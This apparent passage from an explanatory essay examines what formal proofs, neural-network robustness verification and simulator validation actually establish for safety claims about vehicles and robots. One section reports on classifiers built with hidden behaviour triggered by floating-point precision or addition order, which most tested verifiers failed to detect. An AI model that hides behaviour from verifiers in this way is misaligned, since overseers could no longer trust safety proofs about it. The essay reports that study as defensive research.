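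The third step is the most open to challenge. Definitions are hard to review by reading, but engineers can also test them, as DeepMind's researchers did by reintroducing the old defects. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model can serve as an executable reference for fuzzing, so a team can run the same instructions on the model and on a real processor and compare the results. That would probably expose a missing 16-bit limit like the one in CompCert's PowerPC description. Thousands of proofs can use one good description of a processor, so they share the effort of checking it. The effort of checking each program's specification is harder to share, and testing a specification against old bugs only works for programs that have a history of them.

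### Theorems with no surroundings

Mathematicians who use the same tools have less to worry about. When Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate comparator program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This check guards against proving the wrong statement. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* above 2. If someone had typed "for any *n* divisible by 4", the kernel would have accepted a short proof that goes back to Fermat.

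In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof and would have to do that work himself. His difficulty is about insight, whereas whether the theorem is true depends on the statement, the axioms and the checker. Rain changes how the braking car's tyres behave, but it has no effect on prime numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines to state with Mathlib's definitions. DeepMind's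 team needed thousands of lines to describe what a messaging program should do and how an Arm processor running Linux behaves, and somebody still has to compare that description with the processor.

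## Reading a proof about a neural network

DeepMind's team could write down what Signal should do, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so nobody can prove that a neural network labels every stop sign correctly. Researchers usually prove the weaker claim that small changes to an image leave its label the same, because they can state that claim exactly.

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through layers of nodes. Each node adds up numbers from the layer before, multiplied by weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A very common function is the *ReLU*, max(0, *s*), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

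Let pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and write *C*(*x*) for the label that the network gives to image *x*. The network is *locally robust* at *x* with radius ε if:

*C(x′) = C(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.*

As with fuzzing, there are far too many cases to test. With ε = 8/255, each pixel of an ordinary greyscale image can take up to 17 values, so an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels has up to 17⁷⁸⁴ allowed versions, a number with 965 digits.

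### How a verifier bounds the scores

A verifier works with the *margin*, which is the winning label's score minus another label's score. If the margin against every other label stays above 0 for all the allowed images, the label can't change.

Take a toy network with one input *x* and two ReLU nodes, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). Its margin is *m* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*. To check whether the label is safe within ε = 1 of the input 0, the simplest verifier does the following:

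1. It starts with the range of the input, from −1 to 1.
2. It works out the range of each node. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1.
3. It combines the worst cases, so *m* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.
4. It compares this bound with 0. The bound is negative, so there is no proof.

But the label is safe, because *a* + *b* is the size of *x*, so *m* never drops below 0.5. The verifier's calculation allowed *a* and *b* to both be 1, which is impossible.

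A better verifier keeps track of how each node depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, *a* never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and *b* never rises above the line (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives *a* + *b* ≤ 1, so *m* is at least 0.5, and the proof succeeds. In this *relaxation*, the verifier replaces each bent function with a larger region that is easier to calculate with. A property that holds for the larger region also holds for the network, but a failure there is inconclusive because it may involve values that the network never produces. At *x* = 0, for example, the larger region includes values of 0.5 for both *a* and *b*, when both are really 0.

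The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. On each of the ranges *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, both ReLUs are straight lines, so the bounds are exact. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier keeps splitting until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The leading tools therefore compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. If they run out of time, they return "unknown", which a reader should count as unproved.

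### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied a complete method to networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had a table of recommended manoeuvres that took up more than 2 GB of memory, and were exploring replacing it with 45 small networks that together fit in 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen.

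Because the inputs are physical quantities, the researchers could state properties that a pilot would recognize and that apply to whole regions of inputs. One property is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft above stated speeds. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Unlike those tests, a proof can rule out bad advice between the encounters they tried.

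| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
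| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear" or weak left only | 1 | False |

The researchers concluded that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and it required retraining.

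Most of the ReLUs never needed splitting. The researchers often found that fixing about a tenth of them settled the rest. Even so, the 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following year's report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, lists 13 tools and networks of very different sizes:

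| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small photo | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the networks the organisers set as problems, so the last row doesn't show that anyone can routinely verify a network of 138 million parameters. The 18 problems about VGG-16 had six hours in total, an average of 20 minutes each. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

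Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input region matters too. Katz and his colleagues' tool failed on the ACAS Xu property about strong turns, which covered nearly the whole range of distances, angles and speeds, although the network had only 13,000 parameters. A claim that "the network has been verified" should therefore include the input region.

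A reader also needs to know which method produced the result. One of the 2026 entrants, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after a search for counterexamples finds none, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, can switch to a statistical method for large networks. Two researchers had Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Any tool is part of the trusted base unless a separate checker examines its proofs. The competition discourages errors by awarding 10 points for a right answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

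### Fog and other large changes

A correct proof of local robustness can cover very little of what a camera sees on the road. A common radius for small colour photos is 8/255, or about 0.03. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses it in its experiments. Suppose fog mixes 30 per cent white into every pixel. A patch of dark road with brightness 0.1 then rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, a change of 0.27, which is more than eight times the radius. For this patch, the proof covers fog only up to about 3.5 per cent white, which a driver would hardly notice.

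A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, the allowed changes can turn any image plain grey, so proofs for a picture of a stop sign and a picture of a speed limit sign would require the network to give the same grey image both labels. Fog changes all the pixels a lot but in a coordinated way, whereas the definition allows every pixel to change independently.

The proof also applies only to particular images and others close to them. If a tool verifies 90 of 100 test photos, those 90 results are theorems, but any claim about next week's photos depends on how well the 100 represent them. A new camera may change every pixel, and no theorem covers photos of an animal that is absent from the test set.

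Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, tried to replace the small independent changes with realistic ones. They used a *generative model*, a neural network that produces images, as part of the specification:

1. They trained a generator on pairs of images, one clean and one with, say, fog added. It takes a clean image and a short list of numbers *z*, and produces a foggy version that depends on *z*.
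2. They fed the generator's output straight into the classifier, which makes one larger network with *z* as its input.
3. They asked a verifier to prove that the label stays correct for every *z* whose size is at most δ.

The generator's last layer uses S-shaped functions, which, unlike a ReLU, can't be split into a few straight pieces. The researchers enclosed each curve between straight lines and searched for a counterexample. If the counterexample used values that aren't on the true curve, they tightened the lines around that point and searched again. This lets the verifier continue in cases where a single set of lines would be inconclusive.

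They then took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly for each kind of change, and gave the verifier 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many it proved robust, for handwritten digits and for small photos:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photos, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photos, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
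| Digits, shear (slanting the image) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The other 89 fog images at δ = 0.5 include any on which the verifier ran out of time, so the table doesn't show that fog would fool the classifier on all of them. The rows also can't be compared directly, because each generator has its own scale for *z*. An engineer would want to know what visibility in metres δ = 0.5 corresponds to, but there is no such conversion.

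Roughly speaking, even the largest δ, 0.5 in the last column, leaves out most of the fog that the generator can readily produce. The generator measures *z* in standard deviations of a normal distribution. If *z* were a single number, a random draw would lie within 0.5 of the centre only about 38 per cent of the time, and with more numbers it would happen less often.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training the classifier. Ordinary training gave 97.9 per cent accuracy on clean digits but only 71.6 per cent on slanted digits from the generator. Training on generated slants raised accuracy on slanted digits to 96.5 per cent, and the share of images proved robust at δ = 0.1 from 62.4 to 86.6 per cent. Two other training methods had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent, but the verifier proved robustness for 37.0 per cent of images with one and 73.8 per cent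 with the other, a difference not visible from accuracy alone. The gain from training on slants, however, depended on knowing in advance that the digits would be slanted.

The researchers acknowledged that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. Earlier theory shows that, under favourable conditions, the generator can usually produce an image close to the real changed image. A proof about the generated images does not cover the real one unless it also allows for the remaining difference. Software had also created the fog in the training images, so these experiments did not test how well the generator matches real weather.

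The method makes the mismatch easier to find. When the verifier produces a counterexample, a person can look at the image. If it shows a plausible foggy scene, the problem is in the classifier, and if it shows nonsense, the generator needs more data. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so someone still has to look at samples from the generator. Wu and colleagues recommended involving people for this reason. They also noted that their classifiers were smaller than popular ones such as ResNet.

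### The output and the object

Local robustness requires only that the label be stable, so a network can be robust and wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "clear road" is robust at every radius. Researchers therefore usually start from images that a person has labelled and the network gets right, but the proof then depends on that person's judgement about the starting image.

ACAS Xu's properties are closer to what people care about, but they too are about the network's outputs. In the head-on property, the aircraft fly at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second (about 300 m/s each), so they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. An intruder 1,800 feet ahead arrives in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn, which changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees per second, would move it sideways by about 22 feet (7 m). The theorem excludes a glaring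 error, but avoiding the collision would depend on advice that the network gave much earlier. Katz and colleagues did not claim more, and they listed a proof that following the advice avoids collisions as work still to be attempted.

The theorem also applies to the distance the sensors report. If the intruder is 900 feet away but the sensors report 1,600, the network will respond as proved for 1,600 feet.

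Engineers can narrow this gap by verifying the network together with equations for the vehicle it controls. CORA, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, can do this for a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period. The result then covers the car's position, which is what passengers care about, but it depends on the equations. If they use a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and the road is wet, the proof has the same weakness as the one for the braking car.

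### The network that actually runs

The third problem arises inside the computer. Verifiers usually reason about a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but the network that people use rounds nearly every result. In double precision, a standard format that keeps 53 binary digits, the order of an addition can change the answer:

- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Near 10¹⁶ the format can represent only every second whole number, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶ and the 1 is lost. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. Each node of a network computes a long sum, which a graphics processor divides among many small units. The order of addition may depend on the processor, the software, or how many images the network handles at once, and can vary from run to run.

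For an ordinary network the differences are usually tiny and matter only when the margin is close to 0. A proof that the margin is at least 0.5 tolerates much larger differences than a proof that it is merely positive, so it helps to know the proven bound.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, examined the worst case, a network designed to behave differently on different computers. They modified a digit classifier in five ways. They tested the versions sensitive to the order of addition in two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), on ordinary and graphics processors, with one image or ten at a time, and tested those sensitive to rounding in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Where the hidden behaviour appeared, accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network got nearly everything wrong when it processed images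 singly but nearly everything right when it processed ten together.

They then gave modified networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

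Szász and colleagues attributed the four successes in the third row to luck, since they had also proved that the methods offer no guarantee there. The last row is weaker evidence of practical danger, because the hidden behaviour in that network appeared in none of the eight environments where they ran it. They argued that a verifier should still catch it, as it is hard to list every order a complicated system might use. The precision result is stronger evidence, because converting a network from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic is routine.

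The verifiers may still be right about the network as a mathematical object. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would help only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic too. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier that is sound in practice will have to make strong assumptions about the computer on which the network runs. This is easiest if the computer always adds in the same order, because the verifier can then follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the extreme results over all possible orders, which they suspect takes too much computation in general. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has rounding errors that engineers can bound.

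The competition organisers ran into a milder form of the problem. In earlier years they allowed a counterexample to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to obey the limits exactly and recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledged that in these borderline cases the answer can depend on the software that runs the network.

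A company that deploys a verified network can take a similar precaution by recording the processor, library version, precision and batch size (the number of inputs handled at once) that the proof applies to. If someone later changes the batch size, the company needs to check the safety claim again, even though the network's weights are the same.

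## Checking a simulator or a reconstruction against real events

Proofs and simulations of a car and its controller both depend on equations for the car and the road. Engineers can check those equations by performing the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a real road and comparing the results. The strength of this evidence depends on how the engineers built the simulated scene, because they measure part of any scene, infer another part from the measurements, and make up the rest.

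### Recorded, inferred and invented

Four kinds of simulation are common in work on vehicles and robots. A *physics simulator* uses equations for forces, friction and contact to calculate how things move in scenarios that people write. *Log replay* plays back a drive that a car's sensors recorded, with the tested system in place of the original driver. A *crash reconstruction* works backwards from the evidence to the vehicles' speeds and paths. A *scanned scene* is a three-dimensional copy of a real place made from camera or laser recordings, and a physics simulator usually moves the objects in it.

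| Kind | Recorded | Inferred | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Measurements for tuning it, such as braking trials | Friction, masses, delays in the motors | The scenario and the behaviour of other road users |
| Log replay | Sensor data from a real drive | Positions and speeds of other road users | Views from places the recording car never reached |
| Crash reconstruction | Photographs, diagrams, witness statements, sometimes a car's data recorder | Speeds and paths before the impact | The tested car's approach and what its sensors would have detected |
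| Scanned scene | Video or laser scans | Shapes, colours and scale | Hidden sides of objects, often their weight and friction |

The last column is easy to overlook because the invented parts look as convincing as the measured ones. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) got the densities of common materials for a robot simulator called SIMPLER by asking GPT-4 or searching Google, as described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. Those densities are probably good enough for an apple on a table, but an auditor would want to know where they came from if the safety claim depended on weight.

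### Replay and the missing reactions

In the simplest use of a log, engineers show the recorded images to a driving system and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. Researchers call this *open-loop* testing because the system's plan never affects what it sees next. In *closed-loop* testing the system steers, so a small error can grow. *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway work zones, could run closed-loop tests only in the physics simulator CARLA because its real sequences were recorded sensor data.

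In log replay, the tested car moves freely while all other traffic follows its recorded paths and does not react to the car. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes such a simulator. *DriveE2E* (2025), which combines replayed traffic with simulated camera views, lists this lack of reaction as the method's limitation.

Suppose that in the log two cars drive at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and neither brakes. The tested system takes the place of the car in front and brakes at 4 m/s² for something the human driver ignored. The car behind, replayed from the log, continues at 20 m/s and hits it after about 3.9 s, at a closing speed of 15.5 m/s. A real driver who braked equally hard after one second would have lost 20 m of the gap and stopped 10 m behind. The log doesn't contain that reaction because the car in front didn't brake in the real event.

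Replay can also hide a failure. If the recorded driver signalled early and a lorry slowed to let her in, the replayed lorry will still slow even if the tested car never signals. The tested car then merges safely into the gap that the lorry left for the recorded driver.

A test can instead use simulated drivers who react, but the result then depends on how well they are simulated. For this reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training and log replay for testing. With reactive traffic, a poor score could come from the tested car or from badly simulated neighbours. Replay also gives every tested system the same traffic. Reactive traffic is hard to build from a log, too. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) used a neural network to drive the surrounding cars and guided each one towards its final recorded position to keep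 its behaviour plausible, but the cars ended up closely copying their recorded paths. The researchers acknowledged that comparing this traffic with replay couldn't show whether replay is as good as truly reactive traffic.

A replay result is therefore most reliable while the tested car moves much as the recorded car did. A reviewer can check when their movements first differed enough that another driver would have responded, and treat any later crash or near miss as needing investigation.

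The simulated images can also make a test misleading. Once the tested car leaves the recorded path, software has to draw the scene from a new position. In *RECAST* (2026), researchers gave one driving system the same encounters, such as a car cutting in, and changed only how the software drew the other car. The outcomes differed, so a simulated collision may be caused by the drawing rather than by the driving system.

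### The validation procedure

Whatever kind of simulation they use, engineers can check it in six steps:

1. Choose the quantity that matters. For the braking car it is the stopping distance, and a beautiful picture of the road is no substitute.
2. Run matched trials. Each real stop has a simulated partner with the same speed, load, tyres and road.
3. Measure the error in each pair. Subtract the simulated distance from the real one and keep the sign, because only a longer real stop is dangerous.
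4. Set a margin from those errors, and require simulated stops to clear the obstacle by more than the margin.
5. State the domain. The margin applies to the speeds, tyres and surfaces in the trials.
6. Repeat the trials after any change to the car, its software or the simulator.

Robot studies often fall short on the second step. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), a robot system completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked on the real robot. The tasks match, so a reader can see that two simulated successes were misleading. For an older system, Code as Policies, the same paper reports success rates of 50.0 per cent in simulation and 25.6 per cent in reality. The real tasks did not fully match the simulated ones, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the simulator and how much from the different tasks.

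A well-designed comparison can also help locate an error. *ReVeal* (2026) rebuilt one robot's workspace with three reconstruction methods and compared 50 simulated episodes in each reconstruction with 50 real ones. It kept the simulated robot's motor settings the same throughout, so differences between the three simulated success rates come mainly from the reconstruction. However, it had tuned those settings on movements in which the robot touched nothing, so the tuning did not check how the simulated robot grips a cup.

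*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on the real data needed to certify a system trained in simulation. The bound rises when the simulator is less accurate or when the system was only narrowly safe in simulation. If the system is in fact unsafe, no amount of data can certify it.

### A margin from 99 stops

The fourth step needs a rule for turning errors into a margin. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, provides one without assuming the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

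Suppose engineers make 99 real stops from 20 m/s on dry roads and simulate each one. They sort the 99 errors (real distance minus simulated distance) and take the 95th smallest, which is 2 m. Then they simulate a new stop. If the new stop is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all the errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the original 99 only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a chance of at most 5 per cent. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the real stopping distance is at most the simulated distance plus 2 m.

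The simulator predicts that the car stops within 35 m. If an obstacle is 40 m away, the predicted gap is 5 m, which is more than the 2 m margin, so the real stop is safe with probability at least 95 per cent. If the obstacle is 36 m away, the predicted gap is only 1 m, and the engineers can't make that claim. A bad simulator produces a larger margin, but the method is still valid.

The 95 per cent is an average over all runs, including those that fail the test. If only half of new runs clear their obstacles by more than 2 m in simulation, the 5 per cent in which the real distance exceeds the simulated one by more than 2 m could all be in that half, and one in ten of the runs that passed could end in a crash. The guarantee is simplest to interpret when the car always keeps a gap longer than the simulated distance plus 2 m, because every run then passes the test.

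One failure in twenty would also be far too many for brakes. Taking the largest of the 99 errors raises the guarantee to 99 per cent, and 99.9 per cent requires 999 matched runs. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) also uses the largest error, but gives a separate figure for the risk that the sampled errors were unusually small. By its formula, the largest of 99 errors covers at least 95 per cent of new cases with 99.4 per cent confidence.

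Statisticians call the "drawn in the same way" condition *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the runs, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. Tyre wear can violate this condition, for example, if the car makes all 99 stops in one week and its tyres are more worn by the hundredth. The runs also have to be separate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) follows the usual practice in robotics and counts a whole trajectory as one sample, so a stop with 500 speed readings counts as one sample.

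Rain violates the condition. On a wet road the car needs 60 m to stop, but a simulator still set for a dry road predicts 35 m. The error is 25 m, more than twelve times the margin. Nobody could infer this from the 99 dry errors, and 10,000 more dry stops would not help. If someone enters wet-road friction into the simulator, it may predict 60 m correctly, but nobody has measured its error on wet roads.

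Adding a few wet stops to the sample can be misleading too:

| Wet stops among the 99 | The 95th smallest error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A dry error, 2 m | No evidence about wet roads |
| 4 | The largest dry error, perhaps 3 m | The margin can fail on every wet road while the average stays above 95 per cent |
| 10 | A wet error, about 25 m | The margin covers many wet stops but is far too long for dry ones |

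The best remedy here is to make 99 wet stops and calculate a separate margin for wet roads. Applying one margin to a different mix of roads requires extra assumptions. A related method, from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), uses only the dangerous cases. It starts with pairs of simulated and true outcomes, keeps the pairs whose true outcome was unsafe, and checks where a new simulated result would rank among them. This limits the share of dangerous situations that pass without a warning, a share that an average over mostly harmless runs could hide. But engineers need real dangerous cases to use this method, and those are the hardest to get.

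### Correlation without agreement

Many robot studies validate a simulator with a correlation instead of a margin. The usual measure is Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real results lie exactly on a rising straight line. For simulated scores *x* and real scores *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

*r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)*

Take three robots with these success rates:

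| Robot | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated failure | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 60% | 90% |

The simulated and real scores both differ from their averages by +20, 0 and −20 points. The numerator and denominator are therefore both 800, which gives *r* = 1. Yet the simulator understates every failure rate by 30 points. A buyer relying on the simulator who accepts at most 25 per cent failures would approve robot A, which fails half the time.

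The formula for the correlation coefficient *r* subtracts each set of results' average before comparing the two sets, so a constant error doesn't affect *r*. A high *r* can help a researcher choose the best of three robots, but it doesn't show how often that robot fails.

Researchers often add a measure of ranking mistakes, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER. For each robot, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all the robots. Swapping robots with real success rates of 50 and 10 per cent therefore raises MMRV much more than swapping robots with rates of 50 and 48 per cent. In the table above, MMRV is 0, the perfect score, so it doesn't reveal the 30-point error either.

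*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five control systems on a cheap robot arm and in a simulated copy of it. The two rankings matched exactly, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the simulator overestimated every system's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. No constant correction would remove this error, since even subtracting 20 points, the middle of that range, from every score would leave errors of up to 11 points.

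In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the simulated results ranked two control systems correctly in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates were off by an average of 31.4 points. In the ninth comparison, the ranking was reversed, with real success rates of 40 and 35 per cent and simulated rates of 37.5 and 73.75 per cent. The paper says that neither the ranking nor the error can replace the other.

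A simulator can match a robot's real success rate and still get most individual episodes wrong. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 50 real episodes and in 20 of the 50 paired simulations, but never in both members of a pair. The outcomes then agree in only 10 pairs, all of them failures. *SceneRig* (2026) therefore reports agreement episode by episode, along with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Episode-by-episode results are also more useful for a safety claim because an engineer can examine the pairs where only the real robot failed.

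### SIMPLER and PolaRiS

SIMPLER was an influential attempt to find out how realistic a robot simulator has to be. Li and his colleagues wanted it to rank AI models in the right order, and said explicitly that they weren't trying to reproduce real behaviour exactly or to replace real tests. They copied existing test setups for two robots whose tasks included picking up a drink can and opening a drawer. They then:

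1. replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints until it moved like the real one;
2. put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects;
3. matched the colours and textures of the objects and the robot to the real ones;
4. ran the same AI models in simulation and in reality, for about 1,500 episodes altogether.

Across six AI models and three kinds of task with one of the robots, the simulator had an average *r* of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. Ranking the models by their errors on recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave an *r* of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375, so the simulator was clearly better for choosing between them.

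The success rates were less accurate. In a drawer experiment with three AI models, the average gap between real and simulated success rates was 27.2 points with no visual corrections and 13.6 points with all of them. Correcting the drawer and the robot but not the background widened the gap to 32.8 points. The researchers suspected that the mismatch between parts of the scene caused this. Making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate, which is a good reason to repeat the matched trials after each change meant to improve the simulator.

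SIMPLER could also help predict the effects of events missing from its records. In simulation, an AI model called Octo-Base never succeeded with the robot arm's original colouring but succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another model, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the colouring. Nobody had tested this on a real arm, so the researchers wrapped one in gift paper, and Octo-Base again proved more sensitive. They could make this prediction because the simulator let them change the arm's colour. They could not have used it to discover the effects of something nobody had simulated, such as a loose screw.

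SIMPLER's good results did not carry over to every later setup. In *AutoEval* (2025), SIMPLER's scores matched human-run tests less closely than scores from an automated system that tests real robots. Hickok also cites a newer comparison of five control systems over 1,115 real trials, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from those trials. One correlation from 2024 is therefore poor evidence of how well SIMPLER will predict a different AI model's performance in a different room.

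*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made it much quicker to copy a new room into a simulator. A user films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into many small coloured discs that together reproduce how the room looks from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulator. A separate neural network creates the loose objects from photographs, filling in the sides that the camera missed. Friction and other contact settings stay at the simulator's defaults, and the user can estimate the masses. The process usually takes less than an hour.

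The researchers tested several AI models in six real scenes and in simulated copies of them. Each AI model made 20 attempts in each real scene and 50 in each copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores (*r*) averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. In LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with no matching real room, nearly all of the same AI models scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. Copying the actual scene seems to make simulated scores a much better guide to real performance. But the exact values of *r* are uncertain, because there were so few AI models per scene and a real score from 20 attempts can easily be 10 points off by chance.

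Jain and his colleagues got these results after giving each AI model some extra training on simulated demonstrations from other rooms. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the AI models. The extra training changes the network's weights, so anyone who uses this method to support a safety claim should note which version of the network they tested.

They also tested what caused the remaining error. When an AI model saw real camera images but the arm's movements were simulated, its performance didn't drop. When it saw simulated images and the real arm moved, performance fell by about 25 per cent, so for these tasks the images were the problem. The tasks all involved rigid objects, and the researchers acknowledged that soft objects and complicated contact are still hard to simulate. A good score in PolaRiS is therefore no evidence that a robot can fold a towel, and the researchers did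 not think PolaRiS could entirely replace real tests.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Driving researchers have a harder problem, because nobody can stage matched trials of fatal crashes, and such crashes are too rare to wait for. Waymo's self-driving cars covered 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a high-severity collision. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, instead asked what the company's driving system would have done in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs driverless taxis.

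The researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91 of them on roads that had not changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the purpose of the reconstructions. The researchers excluded roles that Waymo's car could not take, such as motorcyclists and pedestrians, and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes with 91 roles to simulate. Waymo's system replaced the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, in 52 simulations and the *responder*, who had to react, in 39.

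For the responder role, the researchers adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, the test would have been too easy. If the original driver was speeding, for example, a system that kept to the limit would arrive later and miss the crash by luck. The researchers ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result.

| Role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
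|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The perfect initiator score is less surprising given that the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without enough room. It is good evidence that the system doesn't make those human mistakes in simulation, but it isn't evidence about new mistakes that only an automated car would make, because no human crash record contains them. The researchers made the same point, and Waymo uses other methods to look for such mistakes.

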